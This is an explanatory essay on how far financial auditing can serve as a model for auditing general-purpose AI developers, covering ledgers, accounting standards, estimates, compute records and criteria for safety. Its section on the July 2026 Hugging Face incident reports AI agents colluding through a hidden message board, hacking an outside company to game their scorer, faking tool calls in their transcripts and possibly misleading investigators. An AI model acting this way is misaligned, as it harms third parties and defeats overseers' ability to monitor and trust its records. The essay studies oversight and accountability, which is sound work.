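# Where the comparison with financial audits fails for general-purpose AI

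## How a financial audit works and why it became a model for AI

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that ends in an opinion on whether they follow agreed accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot go through the company's books themselves. In recent years, US officials, accounting firms and AI researchers have proposed similar examinations of companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and have no single stated use. A developer knows far more about its model and the precautions around it than customers, insurers or regulators can learn from outside, much as managers know more about a company's finances than its shareholders do.

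### From the ledger to the opinion

A company's staff first enter each transaction in the ledger, the complete, cross-checked record that management uses to prepare the accounts. Publicly traded US companies commonly present an income statement, a balance sheet, and statements of shareholders' equity and cash flows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* (2025), a briefing on how the US regulates accountants and auditors.

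By publishing these figures management makes claims about the business, most of them unspoken. Auditors call the claims assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies and inspects their work, recognises five kinds in its standard on audit evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*:

- existence or occurrence: the assets exist, and the recorded transactions took place in the period;
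- completeness: nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing;
- valuation or allocation: the amounts are appropriate;
- rights and obligations: the company controls the assets, and the debts are its own;
- presentation and disclosure: each item carries the right label and description.

Suppose a manufacturer records a $2 million sale in the last week of December. To test whether the sale happened and the amount is right, the auditor can read the contract and the shipping papers, write to the customer to ask what it owes, and recalculate the invoice. These steps won't reveal a sale that the company left out. To find one, the auditor has to start from the shipping papers and look for goods that left the warehouse without an entry in the ledger.

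Under the PCAOB standard, a reply from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than a document from the company's own files, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence passed on by someone else. Collecting more of the same weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality. Answers from company staff are never enough on their own.

Auditors also test the company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent or catch its own errors. For example, if a second person must approve every large payment, the auditor can look for those approvals in the payment records or repeat the check independently. US law requires the management of a public company to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and the annual report must include an auditor's attestation on that assessment.

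Auditors do not read everything. In a given account, they may test every item, select particular items (such as those above a certain amount or any that look suspicious), or draw a sample. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the whole population, so they must use a sample to generalize from part of an account to the rest. The sample has to be drawn from a list, and the ledger provides one for sales, payments and debts.

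An audit ends with the auditor giving one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion, by far the most common, means the auditor found that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to matter to someone who relies on them. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter. An adverse opinion means the auditor found that the accounts do not present the position fairly. A disclaimer means the auditor declined to give an opinion, perhaps for lack of information.

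Even an unqualified opinion offers only what auditors call reasonable assurance. The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons: auditors look at a fraction of the documents, many lines in the accounts rest on estimates, and audit procedures cannot rule out fraud by management. Auditors also do not judge whether the company's strategy is sound or its managers are competent, and they cannot guarantee that it will stay in business. A company can receive an unqualified opinion and fail the following year without the auditor having made a mistake, because the opinion is about the accounts.

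### Accounting standards and auditing standards

An auditor's opinion is based on two separate sets of rules. Accounting standards determine how a company must prepare its accounts, including when to count a sale as revenue and how to value a building. Auditing standards determine how an auditor checks those accounts, including how much evidence is enough and how to report the result.

In the United States, different bodies write the accounting standards and the auditing standards. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, the power to set accounting standards for public companies, but the SEC has always left most of the drafting to the private sector. It currently recognises the standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The Public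 Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also a non-profit corporation, sets auditing standards for listed companies, and the SEC must approve its rules and budget.

A dispute over crypto assets shows how accounting standards, which set what accounts should show, differ from auditing standards, which set how auditors check them. In March 2022 SEC staff issued guidance that companies holding crypto assets for their customers should record a liability, and a matching asset, on their own balance sheets. Critics in Congress and the industry objected that this misrepresented what the companies legally owed, and the SEC rescinded the guidance in January 2025. An auditor could not have settled the dispute, even with unlimited time and access, because the parties disagreed about what the accounts should show. An auditor can test whether the assets exist and who holds the keys to them, but needs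 accounting standards to judge whether the balance sheet reports them correctly.

### How the arrangement came about

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, dates modern auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act after an inquiry into fraudulent companies. The Act required directors to have the books balanced and to submit a balance sheet to auditors. It worked badly. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a British investigation of the audit market, points out that shareholders appointed at least one of the auditors, but nothing ensured that the person was independent or competent. Parliament made audits optional in 1856 and compulsory again, for most companies, only in 1900. By then the courts had settled how much to expect of an auditor. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a judge called him "a watch-dog,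 but not a bloodhound", entitled to trust the company's staff until something aroused suspicion. In the United States, reporting and audits became compulsory for public companies after the stock market crash of 1929, in the period of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and introduced the yearly report on internal controls.

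People who now recommend financial auditing to the AI industry have in mind this late version, which came 158 years after the first Act and includes a public inspector and tests of controls.

### How outsiders examine AI models

Frontier developers are the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack, or what it tends to do, such as deceive its user. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting it to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. The developer then describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards in a report called a system card.

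Some of this testing involves outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the state of third-party assessment in December 2025. They found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, meaning they could send the model inputs and read its outputs. A smaller group had tested certain models before release, though seldom more than a few weeks before. It included the non-profits METR and Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators and developers worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The tests focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, and seldom covered the developer's internal processes or culture. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

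A few engagements went further. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, examining the company's method, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, which allowed it to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues place the sabotage review on the lowest of the four levels of assurance they define, and say that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. Several of the 48 authors work for the evaluators in question, and the paper relies on the authors' own experience where published sources were lacking. The paper is therefore well informed about the practical obstacles, but its recommendations would expand the field these authors work in.

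The survey found that outside evaluators mostly measured properties of models and rarely confirmed particular claims by the developer, in part because developers had not made claims specific enough to confirm. An AI evaluator therefore often has to start from the model, whereas a financial auditor starts from a company's assertions.

### Who draws the comparison

The idea entered US policy through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. When the NTIA asked for public comment on AI accountability in 2023, it said that financial audits create trust in a company's statements, and that audits and similar mechanisms could do the same for claims that an AI system works as intended without causing harm. The agency received more than 1,440 comments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability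 Policy*.

The warmest endorsement came from PwC, one of the largest accounting firms. It urged policymakers to treat the financial reporting system as "the gold standard" for making information about companies reliable, and proposed it as a framework for AI accountability. In the same letter, PwC described the system as "a child of crisis", created after the crash of 1929 and expanded after Enron. PwC has a commercial interest in the comparison, since Mökander lists it with Deloitte, EY and KPMG among the firms that already offer AI auditing or assurance services. Its praise also concerns information about companies' finances, and a system that works well for that may not suit information about models. EY, which has the same commercial interest, was more guarded, noting in its *Comment Letter* that AI had no generally accepted, standardised accountability mechanism and no disclosure regime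 to support one.

The NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024. In the part on finance, the NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), the agency described the division of labour between standard-setters, auditors and the SEC and judged it relatively effective, while acknowledging that it has critics. It then collected from the comments a list of features that AI policy might borrow:

- oversight boards on the pattern of the PCAOB, to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest;
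- a yearly duty for public companies active in AI to assess their controls over risk management, documentation and disclosure, with an auditor attesting to the assessment;
- disclosure of the terms and methods of each audit, because AI audits can take many forms and answer different questions;
- collaboration between companies and regulators on managing risk;
- a federal regulator with authority across sectors to oversee how companies implement AI standards.

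Most of this concerns auditing standards rather than accounting standards. The last item presupposes AI standards but leaves open who would write them. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had proposed a solution in its own comment (CITP, 2023): a consensus-based body that would decide what an AI audit is for, whom it serves, what information it needs and which metrics help. The centre added that, judging by finance and similar efforts on sustainability reporting, such standards would have to be grounded in particular sectors.

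Brundage and colleagues develop the comparison in more detail, arguing that in both fields independent reviewers examine confidential material to judge whether an organisation's public claims are credible and whether its internal safeguards work. In their account, system cards correspond to financial statements, which the organisation prepares and someone else verifies. A developer's safety and security measures, and its methods of accounting for the computing it uses, correspond to internal controls, which they think auditors should assess for effectiveness. Brundage and colleagues would also adopt the distinction between error and fraud, a role for professional judgement, and the principle that an auditor's duty to the public outranks the obligation to the client.

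The first equivalence holds for the roles but is weaker for the content, because GAAP largely fixes what a company's accounts must contain, whereas system cards vary widely. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer could claim no more than "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and an auditor who only verified claims would have to pass it. They therefore want auditors to also measure developers against outside standards, including the law and the industry's informal best practices.

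They also do not treat finance as a gold standard. They cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticized box-ticking audits that risk missing systemic problems. Audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, so an AI audit regime would have to exclude some kinds of deception from its scope or require unusually deep access and testing. Finance has also never closed the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agrees to do.

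Mökander is warier of the analogy. He finds it useful but thinks it "only goes so far", because an analogy can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. He also cites Michael Power's argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Mökander is fairly positive about this, since regular, transparent procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests even where they cannot remove every risk. But that comfort is only worth having if the audit could have produced an unfavorable result, and for AI that depends on whether each part of the financial audit has a working equivalent.

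Most of the equivalents proposed so far come from Brundage and colleagues. The proposal for a yearly attestation on controls comes from the comments to the NTIA, and the one for a standard-setting body comes from CITP.

| Part of a financial audit | Proposed counterpart for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Training documentation, evaluation results, system logs, records of computing use | No complete record of what a model can do |
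| Financial statements | System card | Contents vary from one developer to the next |
| Management's assertions | Developer's claims about safety and security | Many claims are too vague to verify |
| Accounting standards (GAAP) | Standards from a new consensus body; until then law, company policy and industry practice | No generally accepted principles |
| Scope: the accounts of one company for one period | The developer's models, systems and practices | No fixed intended use |
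| Internal controls over financial reporting | Safety and security measures, with a yearly attestation | Little outside testing of whether the measures suffice |
| Tests of records and controls | Evaluations, adversarial testing, document review, staff interviews | Results depend on the tester's skill and access |
| Yearly cycle | Periodic assessment with continuous monitoring in between | Models change faster than auditors report |
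| Opinion giving reasonable assurance | Audit report with a stated level of assurance | No settled way to express confidence about a model |
| Independent auditor | Third-party evaluator | Access, and sometimes funding, depends on the developer |
| Public inspection of auditors (PCAOB) | An "auditor of auditors" for AI | Still a proposal in January 2026 |

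## Records: the missing ledger

A financial audit depends on the ledger. Auditors draw samples from it, trace its entries to outside documents and add up its columns. Developers of general-purpose AI models also keep records, often in vast quantities, but most were not designed for an auditor to check in this way.

### One sale in the books

Suppose a manufacturer sells goods for 1,000 to a customer who will pay next month. The bookkeeper enters the amount twice, as a debit to receivables, the account for money that customers owe, and a credit to revenue. Debits increase what the company owns or has spent, while credits increase what it owes or has earned, or reduce something it owns. When the customer pays, the bookkeeper debits cash and credits receivables, which removes the debt from the books. If the goods cost 600 to make, another pair of entries takes them out of inventory.

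| Event | Debit | Credit | Record outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on credit | Receivables 1,000 | Revenue 1,000 | Customer's order and purchase records |
| Goods leave the warehouse | Cost of goods sold 600 | Inventory 600 | Carrier's copy of the delivery note |
| Customer pays | Cash 1,000 | Receivables 1,000 | Bank statement |

An auditor who doubts a sale can trace the revenue entry back to the order and delivery note, and forward to the payment at the bank. If the customer has not paid yet, the auditor can ask it to confirm the debt. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets the rules for such requests in audits of US listed companies. According to the release adopting the current version (PCAOB, 2023), the auditor selects the items, sends the request directly to the outside party, evaluates the reply, and deals with missing or incomplete answers. Direct contact matters because company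 staff could alter any letters they carried.

The example depends on three properties of the books. The first is that total debits must equal total credits, so a bookkeeper who enters the revenue but forgets the receivable leaves the totals 1,000 apart. This rule doesn't catch a sale that nobody enters, or an invented sale with both halves entered, because the totals still agree. But such errors tend to show up elsewhere. After an unrecorded sale, a stock count shows fewer goods than the books do, and a payment arrives that settles no recorded debt. An invented sale leaves a receivable that nobody pays.

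Outsiders also hold matching records. The customer, the carrier and the bank each recorded part of the transaction for their own purposes, so the manufacturer would have to forge their records or get their cooperation to hide a false entry.

Finally, the opening balance and the year's entries must add up to the closing balance. If customers owed 5,000 in January, and the company then made credit sales of 60,000 and collected 58,000, they must owe 7,000 in December. Any other figure means that an entry is wrong or missing. An auditor who samples from the list of entries therefore knows that the list accounts for the whole balance.

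### What AI logs contain

A developer can record each prompt a model receives and each output it returns. For an agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, the developer can also record every command. These logs can be excellent evidence of what happened on a given day.

The EU's AI Act will make some of this logging a legal duty once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Under Article 12, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify when the system poses a risk, track it after it goes on the market and monitor its operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act does not specify the exact entries for most systems, but for remote biometric identification the log must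 show at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A general-purpose model comes under these rules only when someone makes it part of a high-risk system.

A developer's logs have no equivalent of the accounting rule that debits must equal credits. If someone deletes one conversation out of a million, the rest are as consistent as before. The developer can make later deletions detectable by numbering the entries or by adding to each one a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. But neither method reveals an event that the system never recorded, such as a researcher running a copy of the model on a machine with logging switched off.

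Matching records exist for some uses of a model. A business that pays for access can keep its own copy of the prompts and answers, and it receives an invoice for the volume of text. An auditor could compare these with the developer's log, much as they would check a receivable with the customer. When the developer's own staff or agents use a model internally, no customer holds a copy. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover this internal use because a model can do harm before any outsider has access to it.

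The range of possible behaviour is also open-ended. A log can be complete for March, but a developer who claims that its model won't help anyone build a weapon is making a claim about every prompt anyone might send. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts that are 100 tokens long, and the log doesn't show how the model would respond to prompts nobody has tried.

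A clean log still supports a limited inference. If n independent uses show no failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A million conversations without a failure put the rate below about three in a million, provided that reviewers would have noticed every failure and that future users resemble past ones. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that bound allows 300 failures a day. The bound also doesn't cover someone determined to misuse the model, who is unlike the average past user.

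Auditors can keep complete records of their own work more easily than developers can keep complete records of a model. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible, which would in practice require a log of every prompt the auditor sends and every output the model returns. A second auditor could then repeat the tests and check whether the first had left out unwelcome results. The log would list every test, but it would not show how the model responds to prompts the auditor never tried.

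### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from records that investigators read afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI.

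The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the entries in a software cache that the agents had turned into a message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. From these they established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They dated the first message to the evening of July 8 and followed one agent as it passed its notes to a successor. They also found a probable motive. Many agents had impossible tasks and aimed to trick the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

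Because the board and the transcripts described the same events, METR could check one against the other. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Auditors use the same method when they trace shipping documents to sales in the ledger. However, both sets of records came from OpenAI, and METR could request data but not retrieve it directly from the company's infrastructure.

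It also took some effort to work out which records belonged in the collection. During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from a simple search for the message board's address. That search could only find agents that had used a board people already knew about. Some agents had also communicated through other parts of the cache and through outside services, although METR thinks this was a small share of the traffic.

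The agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR considers it unlikely that agents materially altered the message board, but it can't rule this out, because agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran the board by July 19 and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20. An older board had already disappeared on July 6, when OpenAI replaced the software during a security investigation. Bookkeepers can falsify a ledger too, but the sales it records can't alter it, whereas these agents could alter records of their own activity.

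Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they had identified in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had sometimes been deliberately misleading.

With these reservations, the investigation shows that logs can support a detailed and fairly well-tested account of past behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. The transcripts could contain hints, but a direct answer would require running the model again, and OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents.

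In late July, shortly before its own investigation began, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Auditors could sample from this log, but it would include only incidents that somebody had noticed.

### Past transactions and future behaviour

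*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes retrospective audits, which evaluate what has already happened, from prospective audits, which take place before a system's release or examine how it would behave in conditions that have not yet occurred. An audit of financial records is retrospective. A hospital considering buying an AI model mostly wants a prospective audit, since last month's log is useful to it mainly as a clue to how the model will behave with next month's patients.

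Financial auditing has become less backward-looking. According to Mökander, auditors originally checked past transactions against a fixed baseline, and from the 1980s they also assessed a company's processes to head off risks. Their opinion on the annual accounts still does not cover next year's profit.

When a company wants an outside opinion on its forecasts, accountants use a separate standard, ISAE 3400, *The Examination of Prospective Financial Information*. The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, places it outside the standards for audits and reviews of historical figures because the evidence is different. The accounting firm BDO explains in its *Examination of Prospective Financial Information* that support for assumptions about the future is itself speculative and very different from the evidence available for past transactions.

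The accountant therefore gives two conclusions of different strength. Suppose a company forecasts revenue of 12 million because it expects 1,000 customers to pay 12,000 each. The accountant can give an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions. The accountant gives only negative assurance on the assumptions themselves, stating that nothing has come to light to suggest they are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, similarly permits either limited or reasonable assurance on historical figures, but only limited assurance, the weaker of the two, on the assumptions behind prospective figures.

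An AI auditor could divide a conclusion in the same way. The auditor could confirm with some confidence that a developer ran the tests it described and calculated the results correctly. But the developer's claim that the model will behave as well in use as it did in the tests depends on assumptions about users and circumstances, and an auditor may honestly be able to give only negative assurance on those. Many of the public claims that people would like auditors to confirm are about how a model will behave in use.

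An auditor can run a model before its release, whereas nobody can run next year's sales in advance, so the comparison with forecasts is too pessimistic in one respect. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to send a model inputs of their choice and observe its outputs, because they can attribute what they see to the system itself, however the developer trained it. They add that such tests don't show what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. To answer those questions, an auditor needs other evidence, including the developer's records. The test results also depend on the auditor's skill.

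### Estimates inside the accounts

Accounts also contain many numbers that nobody can trace to a delivery note. The accounting professor Dennis Beresford told Compliance Week that most items other than cash are estimates, and John Keyser, a director at an accounting firm, said that "estimates are always wrong". An older version of the international standard on estimates, issued by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, defines an accounting estimate as an approximation of an amount "in the absence of a precise means of measurement".

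One example is fair value, the price that an asset would bring in a sale. When the asset is rarely sold, the company has to estimate that price with a model. Another is goodwill, the amount that a company paid for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The company must later judge whether the business is still worth what it paid. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2501* treats fair values as estimates and says that estimates generally involve subjective assumptions and uncertain measurement.

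Small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. An asset that will yield 100 million a year indefinitely is worth 2,000 million at a discount rate of 5% and about 1,667 million at 6%. If the auditor has set materiality, the threshold for a material error, at 10 million, that difference is about 33 times the threshold.

Real accounts contain comparable cases. *Extreme estimation uncertainty in fair value estimates* (Christensen, Glover and Wood, 2012) examines estimates reported by public companies. According to its abstract, figures based on management's own models and inputs carried uncertainty many times greater than materiality, and this uncertainty often passed into net income and earnings per share. In *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty* (2017), Eilifsen, Hamilton and Messier report data in which a fairly small change to one input could move a reported value by up to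 50 times materiality. Yet auditors give unqualified opinions on accounts that contain such figures.

Financial auditors can examine an estimate without knowing its right value, by looking at how the company arrived at it. The PCAOB requires them to evaluate the method, the data and the significant assumptions, ordinarily including those that are sensitive to variation, open to manipulation or based on unobservable data. They also ask why a company changed its method or data source, since the change may have produced a more flattering result. An AI auditor could ask much the same questions of a developer that considers its model safe to release. This is a serious reply to the claim that AI can't be audited because a model's safety has no true value on record.

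The reply has a weakness, because accountants have the most doubts about what an audit achieves when it covers estimates. Christensen and his co-authors defend fair values and the worth of audits in general, but they suspect that current standards place an unrealistic burden on auditors when estimates are extremely uncertain. Readers of accounts may not notice this uncertainty, since a wild guess and a firm measurement both appear as a single precise number.

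To test whether more disclosure would help, Eilifsen and colleagues ran an experiment that gave investors either a fairly precise estimate or one about 15 times less precise, with a note stating how far it could move. The investors recognised the precise estimate as more reliable only if they also saw the auditor's materiality threshold. Even then, those who saw the imprecise estimate were no less willing to invest. In a further experiment, people who could compare the two estimates side by side were less willing to invest when the estimate was imprecise. A developer that publishes an error range for a safety result might meet the same problem, because readers would need to know how much error is tolerable, and AI has no settled threshold for that.

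Accounting estimates also rest on records that claims about AI behaviour often lack. A company that sets money aside for warranty repairs has a record of past claims, and a bank has a record of past loan losses. Later repairs and defaults show how accurate the estimates were. *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposes that companies disclose the accuracy of management's earlier estimates, along with the uncertainty in the current ones. AI developers could do something similar by recording, before each release, how often they expect users to defeat a safeguard, and later publishing the actual number. This would work for frequent failures but would provide little evidence about a catastrophe that has never occurred.

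A regulator can enforce the definition of a financial estimate even when no one can observe the true value. In November 2024 the SEC brought a case against the delivery company UPS over an impairment, a write-down of an asset that has lost value. Mondaq reports that the SEC found UPS had not followed the basic principle that fair value is the price a sale would bring. A comparable case about an AI model would first need an agreed definition of what the developer should have measured.

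### Building records for the auditor

In "Making Things Auditable" (1996), Michael Power argues that organisations become auditable by building records for the purpose, so AI's lack of a ledger could be temporary. The history of auditing gives him some support. Mökander notes that the word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and Roman auditors examined accounts that people gave aloud. Auditors only later began to check written records. The British Act of 1844 then required balanced books as well as an examination.

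Legislators could ask AI developers for better records in the same way, including a register of every training run, tamper-evident logs of internal use, and a note of who approved each release and on what evidence. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to see information on training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. Most of these are ordinary business records, and a company could start keeping them well before anyone can predict what a model will do.

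But in a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power describes the audit trail as a process that produces auditable accounts and also shapes the people who keep them, so that they go on producing such accounts. He wants to explain why auditing keeps expanding despite wide criticism from academics and practitioners. An AI developer's staff could learn to produce flawless approval forms and test reports without anyone learning more about the model. Mökander similarly argues that box-ticking in safety audits can create a false sense of security and so make accidents more likely. A new record therefore helps an auditor only if it could reveal something the developer would rather not report.

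Records of computing use come closest to passing that test. They have something like a balancing rule, because the hours in the log must equal the hours available. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in a data centre, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over a 720-hour month. If the logged training runs, tests, customer use and idle time add up to 6.9 million, the developer has 300,000 chip-hours to explain. Outsiders also hold matching records, such as the chip maker's invoices and the electricity supplier's meter readings.

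The missing 300,000 chip-hours are equivalent to about 417 chips running all month. They may have an innocent cause, such as broken chips that nobody logged, or they may have gone into a training run that the developer did not disclose. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the missing hours come to about 4.3 × 10^23 calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, about 23 times as many. The missing hours are therefore too few to train such a model from scratch, but enough for substantial further training of an existing one.

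The calculation assumes that the auditor knows about every chip. If a developer rents more chips from a cloud company under another name, their computing power is missing from the total, just as a bank account may be missing from a company's ledger. A developer could also record a training run as customer use without changing the total. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could rule out significant deception by a developer only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they do not consider that level feasible yet.

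Even a perfect match would not show how the model behaves. Two training runs can use the same number of chip-hours and produce models that behave very differently, because the developer used different data or rewarded different answers. A short round of further training can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. If that took 1,000 chip-hours, it would account for about 0.014% of the month's total, and an auditor looking for a missing 300,000 would have no reason to notice it.

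## Criteria: no generally accepted principles

An auditor with perfect records of a developer's every training run, test and customer conversation could confirm what happened, but would still need criteria for judging whether it was good enough. Financial auditors take theirs from GAAP, the shared accounting rules. Nobody has written an equivalent for general-purpose AI models, and advocates of AI audits disagree about whether auditing can begin without one.

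### What GAAP settles in advance

Two software companies each sell a three-year subscription to an online service for 36,000, and both customers pay in full on 1 January. One company reports revenue of 36,000 for the year, and the other reports 12,000. An auditor can verify both sales from the contracts and bank statements, but this evidence doesn't show which figure is right, because the companies disagree only about what "revenue" means.

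Under GAAP, a company earns revenue as it delivers what it promised, so a service delivered evenly over three years produces 12,000 in revenue each year. The first company has overstated its revenue by 24,000, which it should have recorded as a liability because it still owes the customer two years of service. GAAP therefore lets the auditor determine that the figure is wrong and by how much.

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) determine what counts as revenue, when a company may record it and at what amount. Because US listed companies follow the same rules, investors can compare their accounts. The rules also give meaning to the phrase "presents fairly". In a US audit opinion, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's position fairly in conformity with GAAP. Without the reference to GAAP, the opinion would tell readers little more than that the auditor approved.

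GAAP leaves room for judgement. A company that buys a machine for 100,000 has to estimate how long the machine will last, and an estimate of five years produces twice the annual cost of an estimate of ten. But the company must spread the cost over the machine's useful life and disclose the method, so a reader knows what the figure measures even when the estimate is doubtful.

### Rewriting "this model is safe"

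An auditor who has to check the claim "this model is safe" is like someone auditing the two software companies without GAAP. Someone has to rewrite the claim before any test can begin. It might become "Fewer than 5 in 100 computer science students can take control of a test network that copies a medium-sized company's, given the released version of the model and 40 hours each."

An auditor could test this, but the rewriting required at least eight choices, and a reasonable person could have made each of them differently.

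| Choice | In the rewritten claim | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Break-ins to company networks | Biological weapons, fraud, deception by the model |
| Population | Computer science students | Professional criminals, or people with no training |
| Version | The released model with its safeguards | A copy whose safeguards someone has removed |
| Test | 40 hours on a copied network | 400 hours on a network with defenders at work |
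| Failure | Control of the whole network | Access to a single machine |
| Comparison | None: every success counts | Only successes beyond those of students without the model |
| Threshold | 5 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Certainty | The observed rate is below the threshold | 95% confidence that the true rate is below it |

Suppose 100 students take the test with the model and two succeed. If the limit is 5%, the model passes, because the observed rate is 2%. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model fails, because a model with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer successes about 12% of the time. Only one success or none would pass. If two students in a second group of 100 also succeed without the model, the test gives no sign that the model helped anyone. These are three different verdicts from one experiment, and more testing of the same kind would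 not show which one matches the meaning of "safe".

Better science could settle some of these choices, such as how closely the copied network resembles a real one, but not the threshold, which depends on how many break-ins people will accept in return for a useful model. In US accounting, Congress and the SEC decided who may make such choices, but no one has comparable authority over what counts as a "safe" model.

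Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), several of whom work for Deloitte's Japanese firm, ran into the same difficulty in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* when they listed what an AI audit might try to prove. For "fairness", they note that everyone involved needs to agree on a definition beforehand. For "safety", they suggest asking whether there is any possibility that the system may harm the user. They were thinking mainly of systems that recognise and predict things. For a general-purpose model that answers questions about medicine, law and chemistry, the answer is always yes, so an auditor who took the question literally would have to fail every such model.

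### Whether audits have to wait

NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that respondents to the agency's 2023 request for comment disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria for every aspect. Some were tired of decades of self-regulation by technology companies and did not want to wait any longer. Others expected audits to turn into checklists, or feared "audit-washing", a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for using weak criteria to misrepresent an AI system's performance or risks.

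The agency's own answer depended on the purpose of the audit. It thought audits should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about a system's performance and limits, and about the company's internal controls. It also thought audits of broader qualities should ideally use standardised methods that others can repeat. It recommended making audits compulsory for high-risk systems, as far as regulators' powers allow.

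Auditors can start on this basis without waiting for an AI version of GAAP. However, the developer chooses the criteria, because it chooses the claims. In the subscription example, each company would write its own definition of revenue, and the auditor would confirm that the company had followed it. Both would pass, one reporting revenue of 36,000 and the other 12,000.

Executives from two of the four largest accounting firms voiced their own doubts in Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* in February 2024. Nicola Morini Bianzino, EY's global chief technology officer, expected AI audits to look more like risk management at a financial institution than like a certifying mark, because "I don't know technically how we would do that." Laura Newinski, KPMG's chief operating officer, described a narrower service, an attestation that datasets are accurate and follow certain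 standards. Senator John Hickenlooper, who wanted qualified outsiders to audit generative AI, thought that without baseline standards companies would hire the cheapest auditor.

More recent writers still describe the criteria as missing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with finance, healthcare and software, which have established tools, metrics and expertise. It also notes that the EU's AI Act treats explainability as essential to trustworthy AI but gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it. The interim criteria that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, such as the law and informal industry practice, give auditors a firmer basis than the developer's own claims, but an informal practice can be widespread simply because it is cheap.

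### Two attempts to supply the principles

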